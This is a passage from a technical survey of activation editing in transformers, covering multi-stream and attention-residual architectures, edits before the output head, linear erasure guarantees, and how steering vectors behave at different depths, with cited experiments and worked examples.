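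In mHC, each column of H_res sums to 1, so the mixing preserves the total over all streams. If a researcher adds v to one of four streams and the mixing eventually spreads it evenly, each stream ends up with a quarter of v. A strength α that worked in an ordinary transformer may well be wrong in mHC.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested how well the streams can substitute for each other. They trained a language model with 781 million parameters and four mHC streams, and released it because no open mHC model existed at the time. At a given layer, they set two streams to zero and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They then restored one of the two streams to its values from the intact run and calculated the percentage by which the divergence fell. The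 table gives the averages over layers.

| Pair set to zero | Recovered by restoring the first of the pair | Recovered by restoring the second of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Streams 0 and 1 | 84.40% | 58.69% |
| Streams 0 and 2 | 80.61% | 74.78% |
| Streams 0 and 3 | 71.14% | 66.45% |
| Streams 1 and 2 | 58.47% | 81.10% |
| Streams 1 and 3 | 66.56% | 82.42% |
| Streams 2 and 3 | 72.80% | 71.51% |

Restoring stream 0 while stream 1 stayed at zero removed 84.40% of the divergence, so zeroing stream 1 alone caused less than a sixth of the divergence that zeroing both did. Even in the pair where it helped least, restoring one stream removed 58.47%. Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, since restoring either one removes most of the divergence caused by zeroing both. Streams 1 and 3 are unequal, because restoring stream 3 removed 82.42% and restoring stream 1 removed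 only 66.56%.

The numbers fit the conclusion from the architecture that editing one stream leaves a great deal intact. They are weaker evidence that the streams hold copies of the same information. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams each moved the logits by the same amount in the same direction, zeroing both would change the logits twice as much as zeroing one and produce four times the divergence. Restoring one would then recover 75% without any duplication. The figures for streams 0 and 2, 74.78% and 80.61%, are close to that. The changes in this experiment may be too large for the square rule to hold exactly, but a high recovery doesn't prove redundancy. The measure also covers the whole output, so researchers can't use it to find which streams carry a particular concept.

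The model normally computes the tables H_pre, H_post and H_res from the current state of the streams. Peng and colleagues instead saved the tables from the intact run and reused them in the edited one, so that they could study the contents of the streams without also changing the mixing. But the saved tables depend on the original input, so they could still pass on some information about a concept even after a researcher removes it from all four streams. A test of a removal therefore needs to let the model recompute the tables from the edited streams.

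### Attention residuals

The Kimi Team, which develops the Kimi language models, introduced attention residuals in 2026. In an ordinary residual stream every earlier output has a weight of 1 in the sum, whether or not the next sublayer has any use for it. With attention residuals, each sublayer chooses its own weights. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, gives the formulas:

α_(t,i) = exp(q_t · RMSNorm(o_i)) / Σ_j exp(q_t · RMSNorm(o_j))

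h_t = Σ_i α_(t,i) o_i

The vector o_0 is the token's embedding, and o_1, o_2 and so on are the outputs of the earlier sublayers. The model stores each of them separately. Each sublayer has its own learned vector q_t, which doesn't depend on the input. The weights α_(t,i) add up to 1. The sublayer reads h_t, which the model computes by attention over depth instead of over tokens.

Suppose a sublayer's input is the average of five sources, each containing one unit of a concept. The input then contains 5 × 1/5 = 1 unit. If a researcher removes the concept from only the most recent source, the other four still contribute 0.8 units. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream at the same point would be the sum of all five sources, so one edit to the stream would remove the concept completely.

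Editing the mixture h_t removes the concept from the input of only one sublayer, because the next sublayer makes a new mixture from the stored sources. If it gives equal weight to the original five sources and the one new output, five sixths of its input is unedited.

An edit can also change the weights. RMSNorm removes a source's length before the model scores it, so shrinking a source doesn't change its weight, but changing its direction can raise or lower its score. If an edit halves exp(q_t · RMSNorm(o_i)) for one of the five sources, that source's weight falls from 1/5 to 1/9, and the unedited sources supply the other eight ninths of the input. Su's derivation for small changes likewise splits a source's influence into a part that comes from its contents and a part that comes from its effect on the weights. A source set to zero has a score of 0, so it still receives some weight but contributes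 nothing to the input.

In the full version of attention residuals, the cut at a given depth consists of every source stored so far, at every token position. Halfway through a transformer with 24 blocks, these sources are the embedding and 24 sublayer outputs. That makes 25 vectors per token, compared with one in an ordinary transformer. The edit has to overwrite the stored vectors, because if it only changes a temporary copy as one sublayer reads it, the next sublayer still reads the originals.

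The block version needs a smaller cut. It groups consecutive sublayers into blocks, which usually span several transformer blocks. Inside a block, the sublayer outputs add up as they do in an ordinary residual stream. At the end of the block, the model stores the sum as one source and starts a new sum from zero. Each sublayer reads a weighted mixture of the embedding, the finished sums and the current partial sum, so the cut must include all of these. The partial sum is the easiest to mistake for the residual stream because the code updates it in the same way, but in the fifth block, an edit to the partial sum misses the embedding and four finished sums.

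How much a partial edit misses depends on the weights, which trained models do not spread evenly. Su measured the spread in models with 48 sublayers and about half a billion parameters, using an effective number of sources that equals k when the weight is split equally among k sources. At the last reading point, this number was 19.02 out of 49 sources for the standard full version and 3.62 out of 9 for the version with eight blocks. Editing a heavily weighted source could therefore have a larger effect than in the example with equal weights. But every reading point has its own q_t, so a source with little weight at one may have a large weight at another.

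The cut is small at both ends of such a network. Before the first sublayer, the embedding is the only source. After the last sublayer, the model computes a final weighted mixture of the stored sources for the output head and does not read them again.

Several related designs keep more than a list of past outputs. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds the weighted mixture to it, so the cut consists of the stream and the stored sources. Qin and colleagues propose a version that also combines each source with the same source at earlier tokens, up to 11 positions back, so an edit to a single token can leak even at a step without ordinary attention. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) adds a table of numbers that summarizes all the earlier outputs, and a second table that controls how the model updates the first. The cut then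 consists of the residual stream and both tables.

González-Martínez and colleagues also offer a useful way to check an unfamiliar design, which is to describe it by the state it passes from layer to layer and the operations that read and write that state. An ordinary transformer passes on one vector per token, mHC passes on several, and attention residuals pass on a growing list. The complete state between two layers is a cut if nothing else from earlier in the computation enters later.

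### Released models with these designs

These architectures are now used beyond small experiments. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an openly released language model with 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The model uses the block version of attention residuals, in which each block here covers eight sublayers, or four transformer blocks, so its 48 transformer blocks produce 12 sums by the end. If the model also keeps the embedding as a separate source, as the standard block version does, the largest cut contains 13 vectors per token.

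The same model has another path that an edit could miss. Yandex replaced ordinary attention in 36 of the model's 48 attention sublayers with a method that compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state. If a researcher switches on an edit after the model has read the prompt, those states still contain information from the unedited run, just as cached keys and values would.

According to Su, the much larger Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, and each sublayer selects from at most nine sources. Qin and colleagues name DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a model trained with mHC at trillion-parameter scale.

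More models may adopt such connections because they appear to improve performance. In Yandex's tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, the block version lowered the training loss by about 0.017 and raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, by about 3 points. Qin and colleagues estimate that a standard transformer needs 1.35 times as much computation as one with attention residuals to reach the same loss, and 1.30 times as much as one with mHC. Anyone applying an older model's editing method to a new model should therefore check what the new model passes between its layers before choosing where to edit.

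### Encoder-decoder transformers

Some transformers, including many built for translation, have an encoder that processes the source text and a decoder that generates the result. *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (2024) formally defines every decoder block as having two attention sublayers. One attends to the text generated so far, and the other attends to the encoder's output.

The encoder's output therefore enters the decoder again at every block. If a researcher removes the name of a city from the decoder's residual stream before block 4, the second attention sublayer in block 4 or any later block can copy it back from the encoder's output. At that depth, the cut consists of the decoder's stream and the encoder's output, both at all positions.

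A smaller cut is enough if the concept comes only from the source text. That information reaches the decoder only through the encoder's output, so the researcher can edit this output once, at every source position, and leave the decoder alone. The edit has to come before the decoder computes its keys and values from the encoder's output, because the decoder normally computes them once and reuses them for every word it generates.

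## Editing just before the output head

The extra connections described above all rejoin the main path before the network produces its output. In a standard transformer, the last place to edit before the output head is the residual stream after the final block, at the position where the model predicts the next token. Only the final normalization and the head come after this vector, and neither receives any other input from earlier in the network. This site is the safest against a bypass because the researcher only has to edit one vector and has no other connections to trace.

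### What the head computes

The last steps of the network are

logits = W · norm(h)

In GPT-2 small, which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, examine in detail, h is a vector of 768 numbers. Normalization keeps that length, and W has 50,257 rows and 768 columns. Each row w_i belongs to one token, whose logit is the dot product w_i · norm(h). After the softmax, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is

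p_i / p_j = exp((w_i − w_j) · norm(h))

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* notes that predictions have a simple log-linear form only in the last layer. The last layer is therefore the only place in the residual stream where a researcher can work out an edit's effect on the output by hand.

Take a head with two classes and a state of three numbers, and leave out the normalization for now:

W = [[1, 0, 2], [0, 1, −1]], h = (2, 1, 1)

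The first logit is 1·2 + 0·1 + 2·1 = 4, and the second is 0·2 + 1·1 − 1·1 = 0. Suppose the third coordinate holds a concept that the researcher wants to remove. Setting it to zero gives h = (2, 1, 0), with logits of 2 and 1. The margin between the classes falls from 4 to 1, and the probability of the first class from 98% to 73%.

The third coordinate matters because both rows have a nonzero weight there. In general, moving the state by αv changes a linear score by α(w·v):

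w · (h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

Moving along v therefore leaves the score unchanged exactly when w is orthogonal to v. The probabilities stay unchanged under a weaker condition, that w_i·v is the same for every row w_i. Moving along v then adds the same amount to every logit, and this cancels out in the softmax.

In the example, v = (−2, 1, 1) is orthogonal to both rows. Adding it to h gives (0, 2, 2), and the logits are still 4 and 0.

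### The effect of normalization

If RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1 comes before the head, it divides the original state by √(6/3) ≈ 1.41 and the state with the third coordinate set to zero by √(5/3) ≈ 1.29. The smaller divisor makes the other two coordinates about 10% larger than the original divisor would.

| Edit | State | Logits without normalization | Logits with RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
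| None | (2, 1, 1) | 4 and 0 | 2.83 and 0 |
| Remove the third coordinate | (2, 1, 0) | 2 and 1 | 1.55 and 0.77 |
| Add (−2, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 2) | 4 and 0 | 2.45 and 0 |

The last edit now changes the output even though the head has no weight on v. It lengthens the state vector, so normalization shrinks the first logit by 13%. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but the network becomes less confident.

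Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that work this way in trained language models. About a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's final state have almost no direct effect on the logits, and a few neurons in the last MLP write large vectors almost entirely along them. To see how these neurons affect the output, they fixed each one at its average activation and measured the change in loss, then repeated the measurement with LayerNorm's divisor frozen at its original value. Freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect for the six neurons of interest but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

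*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reported that raising the activation of a neuron that writes mainly to directions the output head barely reads makes the model less certain but largely preserves the order of the tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing the three strongest of these neurons hardly changed the loss in versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, which suggests that the neurons act through LayerNorm. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) attributes a similar effect to RMSNorm. Projecting out a direction that the head barely reads can therefore change the model's confidence by changing the divisor used in normalization. A researcher can separate this effect from the edit's direct effect on the logits by recomputing the logits with the divisor from before the edit.

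Whether an edit belongs before or after normalization depends on its purpose. An edit meant to remove a coordinate completely belongs before normalization. For example, the states (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 5) differ only in the third coordinate, so removing that coordinate first makes them identical. Removing it after RMSNorm leaves (1.41, 0.71, 0) and (0.63, 0.32, 0), which still differ because RMSNorm has already divided each state by a number that depends on the third coordinate.

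Linear erasure works better after normalization than before it. Suppose class A is always at (1, 1), while class B is at (1, 0) half the time and at (1, 2) the other half. Both means are (1, 1), so linear erasure is complete. After RMSNorm, class A still has a mean of (1, 1), but class B has a mean of about (1.02, 0.63), and a linear reader can use the difference. The researcher should therefore fit the erasure to the vectors that the head multiplies.

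Because of the learned gains g, a row w of W acts on the unnormalized state as g ⊙ w, so a direction orthogonal to w may not be orthogonal to g ⊙ w. Stolfo and colleagues avoid this problem by folding the gains into W before analysing it.

### Matching what the head reads

An edit must match the size of the vector it changes. For GPT-2 small, a steering vector needs 768 numbers and a projection matrix needs 768 rows and 768 columns. A vector with 50,257 numbers fits only after the head, where it changes the logits directly.

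With image classifiers, the researcher has to check whether the network pools its features before the head. Suppose the last layer produces a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels, and the network averages over the 49 positions, so the head receives 2,048 numbers. Projecting v out at every position has the same effect on the pooled vector as projecting it out once after pooling, because averaging and projection are both linear. Adding v at a single position adds only v/49 to the pooled vector. If the network takes the maximum over positions, editing before and after pooling can give different results.

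Some vision transformers add a class token to the patch tokens that represent regions of the picture, and their output head uses only the class token. In others, the head uses the average of the patch tokens. After the last attention sublayer, an edit can affect the output only if it changes the tokens that the head uses.

One state can also feed several heads. An edit to that state reaches all of them, but its effect on each depends on that head's weights. In the example above, adding (−2, 1, 1) leaves both class logits unchanged before normalization, but it would add 1 to the output of a second head that reads only the third coordinate. The researcher has to check each head and make sure none branches off before the edited site. For instance, a head that outlines objects in a picture may read the grid before pooling, so an edit to the pooled vector would miss it.

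### Vectors estimated at another layer

The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so adding a steering vector from layer 5 at the last layer raises no error. But the same direction may mean something different there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) compared the stream's covariance across the layers of Pythia 12B, a language model. The covariance, which describes how much the stream varies in each direction and which coordinates vary together, drifted steadily with depth. The paper reports that it often changes sharply at the final layer.

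Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted steering vectors for 12 tasks, such as giving an antonym or the past tense of a word. Each vector was a model's average activation when given 15 examples of the task minus its average activation when given none. Across six models, the vectors worked best when added at layers 2 to 8. Some gave more than 90% accuracy, yet when Nadaf passed them through the model's final normalization and head, the highest-scoring tokens were incoherent. He concludes that the vectors encode instructions for later computation instead of answers. An edit just before the head leaves no later blocks to carry out such instructions, so adding one of these vectors there would probably just raise the scores of the incoherent tokens. It is safer to estimate the vector again at the site of the edit.

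Nadaf also tried to correct for changes in coordinates between layers. His correction could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix coordinates, so a rotation between layers could still explain part of the result.

Even at the right layer, the direction the head reads for a concept may be the wrong one to add. Suppose a head separates past from present tense along a = (1, 0) and plural from singular along b = (1, 1). Adding a to the state raises both scores by 1, since a·a = 1 and b·a = 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the tense score by 1 and leaves the other unchanged.

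*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the underlying reason. Multiplying every row of W by an invertible matrix A and the state by the inverse transpose of A leaves the logits unchanged. Rows and states therefore transform differently when the coordinates change, so the angle between them has no fixed meaning.

Park and colleagues proposed a correction, the causal inner product, which *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) summarizes. It uses the covariance Σ of the rows of W to turn a direction the head reads into a direction to add:

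direction to add = Σ⁻¹a

If the tokens vary equally and independently along a and b, then Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and Σ⁻¹a = (1, −1), the direction that changes only the tense. In real models the separation is approximate. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats inner products near zero as a sign that two concepts are roughly separable, and larger ones as a sign that some association remains.

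### What linear erasure guarantees at a softmax head

*LEACE* defines its linear erasure guarantee for predictors of the form b + Wx, which is how the output head computes its logits from the normalized state. Complete erasure at this site therefore gives each logit the same average for every value of the concept. The network's probabilities and predicted classes can still depend on the concept, because converting logits to probabilities and picking the class with the highest logit are both nonlinear steps.

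Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) worked out the consequences in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, correcting an assumption in earlier work, including some of Ravfogel's own. They proved that if no linear classifier with a threshold can predict a two-valued concept from the state, the class predicted by a two-class head can't reveal the concept either. A two-class head is itself such a classifier, because it checks whether one linear score is above a threshold. Anyone who guesses the concept from the predicted class is therefore using a threshold classifier on the state, and under the proof's condition no such classifier can predict the concept.

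A version of this result also holds when erasure is imperfect. Suppose both values of the concept are equally common and no linear classifier can predict the concept with more than 51% accuracy. Then the head's rate of predicting either class differs by at most two percentage points between inputs with one value of the concept and inputs with the other.

The condition requires more than equal class means. Suppose class A always has a score of 1, while class B has a score of 2 in 90% of cases and −8 in the other 10%. Both means are 1, so linear erasure is complete by the definition in *LEACE*. But a two-class head with a threshold of 1.5 still places 90% of class B above the threshold and none of class A. Someone who relies on the two-class result should therefore test threshold classifiers directly.

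With more than two classes, even the stricter condition isn't enough. Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. Put group A at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both means are (0, 0). Now use a head with four classes and these rows:

w_1 = α(1, 1), w_2 = α(−1, 1), w_3 = α(−1, −1), w_4 = α(1, −1)

At the point (1, 1), the logits are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the first class gets a probability of 99.5%. Each of the other points gets its own class in the same way, so the predicted class reveals the quadrant and therefore the group. The average logits are still zero for both groups, and the leak comes entirely from choosing the largest logit.

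Ravfogel and colleagues then ran tests on real data, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They represented each biography by the final class-token vector of the language model BERT and removed gender with RLACE, a linear method. Two-class heads trained to distinguish professions leaked little about gender. However, heads trained specifically to reveal gender could recover almost all of the information about it with four to eight classes.

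These results show that an output head can leak the concept, but not how much an ordinary head leaks. A language model's head has tens of thousands of rows, so linear erasure does not guarantee in general that the chosen token reveals nothing about the concept. A direct test is to train a classifier to predict the concept from the model's outputs.

### Editing through the vocabulary

The head also offers a way to design an edit in terms of words. The researcher converts the state into token scores, changes some of them and converts the result back into a state. At earlier layers this requires a "lens", a shortcut from an intermediate state to the vocabulary. The logit lens skips all the remaining blocks:

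logit lens(h) = W · norm(h)

At the last layer this is exactly what the network computes, but at earlier layers it assumes that the stream already uses the final coordinates. Belrose and colleagues found that it often failed to give plausible predictions. Their tuned lens first translates the state with a learned matrix A_l and offset b_l for each layer l:

tuned lens(h) = W · norm(A_l h + b_l)

Each of the lens's translators was trained to match the model's final predictions. An experiment on Pythia 410M tested whether the model relied on the same directions as the lens by removing directions from the residual stream at layer 18. The more a removal changed the lens's prediction, the more it tended to change the model's own (a rank correlation of 0.89).

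Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, turned both lenses into editing methods. For the logit lens, they compute z = Wh, set the chosen token's score to α times the largest score in z, and map the result back with a pseudo-inverse W⁺:

h′ = W⁺z′

W has far more rows than columns, so most sets of scores don't correspond to any state, and the pseudo-inverse finds the state whose scores are closest to the requested ones. For example, if a head has three tokens and W has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), requesting an increase of 3 in the third score alone gives a state change of (1, 1), which raises the scores by 1, 1 and 2.

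An exact pseudo-inverse would at least return an unedited state unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues used a low-rank version, which loses part of it. Converting a state to token scores and back without any edit caused an error of 52% of the state's length in Gemma 2 2B and 22% in GPT-2 small, but only 0.005% in Llama 2 7B. One can avoid this error by adding only the intended change:

h′ = h + W⁺(z′ − z)

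This formula also connects lens edits to the causal inner product. With an exact pseudo-inverse, raising token i's score by δ adds δ(WᵀW)⁻¹w_i to the state. If the rows of W average to zero, WᵀW is proportional to their covariance Σ, so the edit has the same direction as Σ⁻¹w_i.

Bhalla and colleagues tested edits on ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, and counted an edit as successful if the topic appeared in the model's text. Among edits that kept the text about as coherent as usual, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Both did better than ordinary steering vectors, but asking the model to write about the topic worked better than either lens. The measure is biased towards lenses, because raising a word's score is the most direct way to make that word appear. The method can fail for a concept without its own tokens. For example, the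 researchers could not use the logit lens to make a model answer in French.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change at layer l affects the final state at the current and later tokens. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J_l, and the lens computes W · norm(J_l h) for a state h. Each row of WJ_l is a direction for one token at layer l. To swap two concepts, the researchers read the state's coordinates along two of these directions, exchange them and write them back. This leaves the part of the state orthogonal to both directions unchanged, which avoids the reconstruction error of converting the whole state to the vocabulary and back.

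Lenses translate between layers, but they may not preserve the steps of the model's reasoning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the tuned lens mainly shows what a model is likely to predict and may hide intermediate steps. An edit designed with the tuned lens may therefore change the model's answer without changing the reasoning behind it.

### What a late edit leaves unchanged

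The same problem is worse just before the head, because every block has already run by then. Suppose a system that screens job applications lowers every woman's score by 2 in an early block. Its final state has one coordinate for gender, g (0 for men and 1 for women), and another for the score, s = 5 − 2g. If the head uses only s, projecting out g leaves the scores unchanged, at 5 for men and 3 for women.

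Linear erasure fitted to the whole final state would do better, because it would equalize the average of s, which differs between the groups. But it would equalize the averages regardless of why they differ. If one group also had more relevant experience on average, it would remove that difference too. Removing gender before the block that lowers the scores would prevent the unfair difference from arising, because that block would lack the information it needs.

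Late layers may also represent a concept less directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that representations tied to the next output replace abstract concepts in the final layers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five while following an instruction to introspect, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" in the middle layers, but showed the next token in the last few layers. Trying to edit introspection at the final state may therefore change little except the choice of words.

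Editing just before the output head leaves the concept intact in all the earlier layers, where anyone with access to the activations can still read it. The cached keys and values also carry it forward to later tokens, so the researcher has to repeat the edit at the final state for every token the model generates.

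## Choosing how early or late to edit

An edit after the last block is easy to check, but no blocks remain to process the edited activations. In a standard transformer, an edit to the residual stream between two earlier blocks also cannot be bypassed if it covers every position. Researchers therefore have to choose the depth by the edit's effect. To compare models of different sizes, they often use relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the number of layers.

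### How an added vector fades

Most blocks make the stream longer. If a block adds u to the stream r, the new squared length is

|r + u|² = |r|² + |u|² + 2(r·u)

The stream gets shorter only if u points against r strongly enough for the last term to outweigh |u|². Suppose r has length 10 and every block adds a vector of length 10. If all these vectors point the same way as r, the stream reaches length 100 after 9 blocks. If each vector is at right angles to the stream it is added to, the stream takes 99 blocks to reach that length.

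Later blocks could write longer vectors to keep up with the stream's length, but *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) gives two reasons this is hard in current transformers. Training usually includes weight decay, which penalizes the large weights that a block would need. Each block also works on a normalized copy of the stream, which doesn't contain the stream's length, so the block can match its output to the average length over all tokens but not to the length at a particular token.

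In their experiments, the stream of a standard model became up to 120 times as long as the stream of a redesigned model that controls how far each layer can turn it. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports how the stream's length differs between layers within a single model, the 26-layer language model Gemma 2 2B. The length was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. A vector of length 5 would be 6.7% as long as the stream at layer 22 and 2.7% as long at layer 24.

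Whether dilution is an argument against early edits, as is often assumed, depends on what the researcher holds equal. In the earlier example, a vector of length 5 is half as long as the stream at an early block, where the stream's length is 10, and a twentieth as long at the end, where the stream's length is 100. The same vector added after the last block is also a twentieth as long as the stream. The skip connections carry the early vector to the end in full, so both edits make the same direct contribution to the final state, but the early edit also changes what all the blocks in between compute.

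The comparison changes if the researcher fixes the edit's size relative to the stream. An edit half as long as the stream would have length 50 at the end, so its direct contribution would be ten times that of the early edit. A claim that early or late edits are stronger is therefore hard to interpret without the lengths of the vectors.

The vector's share of each later block's input shrinks, so the first few blocks after the edit receive a large change and the last ones a small change, unless something amplifies the vector on the way. If each of 30 blocks increases the stream's component along v by 8%, that component grows about tenfold and keeps pace with the stream in the example. Blocks can also counteract the vector, which is a separate problem from dilution.

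Projection, by contrast, sets the component along v to zero whether the stream has length 10 or 100, though later blocks can write to v again.

### A vector that normalization holds back

Normalization can weaken some vectors far more than others. If v is short and at right angles to the stream r, adding it changes a sublayer's normalized input by roughly

g ⊙ v / RMS(r)

The change is small if the stream has a large norm or if the learned gains g are small in the coordinates where v is large. With gains of (0.1, 2), the vector (3, 0) changes the input by 0.3/RMS(r), while the equally long vector (0, 3) changes it by 6/RMS(r), 20 times as much.

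Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found what looks like a case of this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model with 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. They kept the model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a single steering vector at one layer, then repeated this for every layer. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, a program checked the answers, and training adjusted the vector to make correct solutions more likely. They measured average accuracy on six mathematics tests, once sampling each token from the model's probabilities and once always choosing the most likely token (greedy decoding).

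| Vector trained after layer | Accuracy with random sampling | Accuracy with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| 0 | 35.1% | 37.4% |
| 15 | 39.2% | 43.9% |
| 22 | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| 23 | 20.9% | 31.4% |
| 24 | 21.1% | 33.4% |
| 25 | 38.2% | 40.8% |
| 26 | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| 27 (last) | 29.4% | 38.7% |
| All weights trained, no vector | 43.8% | 46.0% |

Vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 did much worse than those at the layers on either side. To find the cause, the researchers trained more vectors at each step between layer 24's MLP and layer 25's MLP. A vector added just after the normalization at the entrance to layer 25 did about as well as one added after layer 25. They concluded that this normalization limits the effect of a vector added before it.

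The position of the successful edit supports them. That edit added a vector after the normalization, where it directly reaches only layer 25's attention, while a vector added to the stream reaches everything that follows. The narrower edit did better despite its smaller reach, so the wider edit's problem was probably that too little of it got through. Training could in principle have made up for a uniform loss by lengthening the vector, but the skip connection would also have carried the longer vector past layer 25, where it might have done harm.

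The dip also shows that a bad layer can sit between two good ones, so testing only every fifth layer could be misleading. The researchers averaged the scores over three repetitions of the evaluation, but these repetitions don't show how much retraining the vectors would change the scores.

### What the remaining blocks add

The vectors in the last row of the table, after layer 27, act only through the final normalization and the output head. Sinii and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without this vector on 1,000 problems. The vector most increased the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Most of the vector's benefit thus came from changing the first word of the answer.

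The same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, shows that this kind of edit can be weak. The last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step" as the first word. With sampling, it raised accuracy from 11.7% to 14.7%, while training all the weights gave 26.4%. With greedy decoding, it made practically no difference (21.6% against 21.5%), and adding "Step" to the prompt worked better. The likely reason is that the vector pushes in the same direction at every token, so its effect can't be limited to the first word.

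A vector added one layer before the last gets its extra strength from the one block that still follows it. Sinii and colleagues took the vector they had trained after layer 26 of the Qwen model and moved it, unchanged, to other positions. When they added it after the last block, accuracy fell to roughly the level of the last-layer vector. When they added it inside the last block, between attention and the MLP, it kept over half of its benefit. Since the vector and its length were the same each time, the difference must come from how the last block processed it. In Llama, adding the vector at the same position inside the last block preserved about 70% of the benefit.

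Attention had little to do in this case, and a short calculation explains how a vector can pass through it anyway. The weights a_j in a head's sum of value vectors add up to 1. If an edit adds the same vector s to the head's input at every position, each value changes by W_V s, and the output becomes

Σ_j a_j (value_j + W_V s) = Σ_j a_j value_j + W_V s

The added term doesn't depend on the attention weights, whereas an edit at a single position would reach other tokens only in proportion to the attention they give that position. In the Qwen model, feeding the vector into the values of just one head recovered the rest of the benefit lost by moving it past attention. Feeding it into the queries or keys of any one head, which determine the attention weights, had little effect.

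Later blocks may pass along a vector added much earlier, or they may turn it into something else. Sinii and colleagues subtracted an unedited run's stream from an edited run's at every later layer. They used cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) to measure how consistently this difference pointed in one direction across tokens. When they added a vector at layer 0 of the Qwen model, the average similarity between a single token's difference and the mean difference was 0.96 one layer later, fell to 0.31 at layer 25, and rose to 0.57 at the last layer.

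The network therefore turns a constant vector into changes that vary with the token but still share a direction. These changes look quite different from the vectors that training finds at later layers. The change caused by the layer 0 vector had a similarity of 0.31 to the vector trained at layer 1, but only 0.12 to the one trained at the last layer.

Vectors that point in different directions could still have the same effect. The researchers tested this at layers 14 and 15 by training new vectors constrained to be orthogonal to the original ones, and the new vectors did worse. They conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. At the final state, however, vectors at layers 0 to 26 caused fairly similar average changes, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector caused a different change, with a similarity of only about 0.21.

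The best layer to edit can still come after the first. In the Qwen model, the highest scores with sampling were about 40%, at layers 14 to 16. In Llama, the best was 24.7% at layer 9, against 21.0% at layer 0 and between 20% and 22% for layers 24 to 30. An edit at layer 0 comes before attention has gathered any context, so the network has to do all the work of relating the vector to the problem. Nadaf's task vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, which fits the same broad pattern of a useful range that starts a little way into the network and ends well before the output.

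### Late edits in Gemma

Khan and colleagues tested a different kind of vector, directions from sparse autoencoders that seemed related to refusing harmful requests. They added each direction to the stream with coefficients from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Directions that never reached the threshold |
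|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 77% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 85% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 48% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 86% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 72% | 0% |

In both Gemma models, more directions failed at the deeper layer. At layer 24 of the smaller model, 92% of the way through, the generated text broke down so often that the researchers excluded the results from their main analysis. Relative depth is useful because layer 20 is more than three quarters of the way through the smaller model but not quite halfway through the larger one.

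The experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of dilution, because it used the same coefficients at every layer while the stream grew. The directions that failed at layer 36 of the larger model still had an effect when the researchers subtracted them with a coefficient of 20. This suggests that the directions needed a larger coefficient. Khan and colleagues recommend choosing the range of coefficients separately for each layer.

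Their explanation for the breakdown at layer 24 is less convincing. They say the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force there because the stream was longer. But under their formula, h + αv, the size of the edit doesn't depend on the stream, so a longer stream would make the edit relatively weaker. If they instead scaled the coefficients with the stream's length, the edit would have the same relative size at both layers. Neither reading explains why the text broke down at only one of the layers.

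The refusal counts are also least reliable at large coefficients, which directions at late layers tended to need. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", which found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified. Agreement with the judge fell to 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at a coefficient of 20. The results support the view that late edits have greater drawbacks in these models, but they don't establish how much greater.

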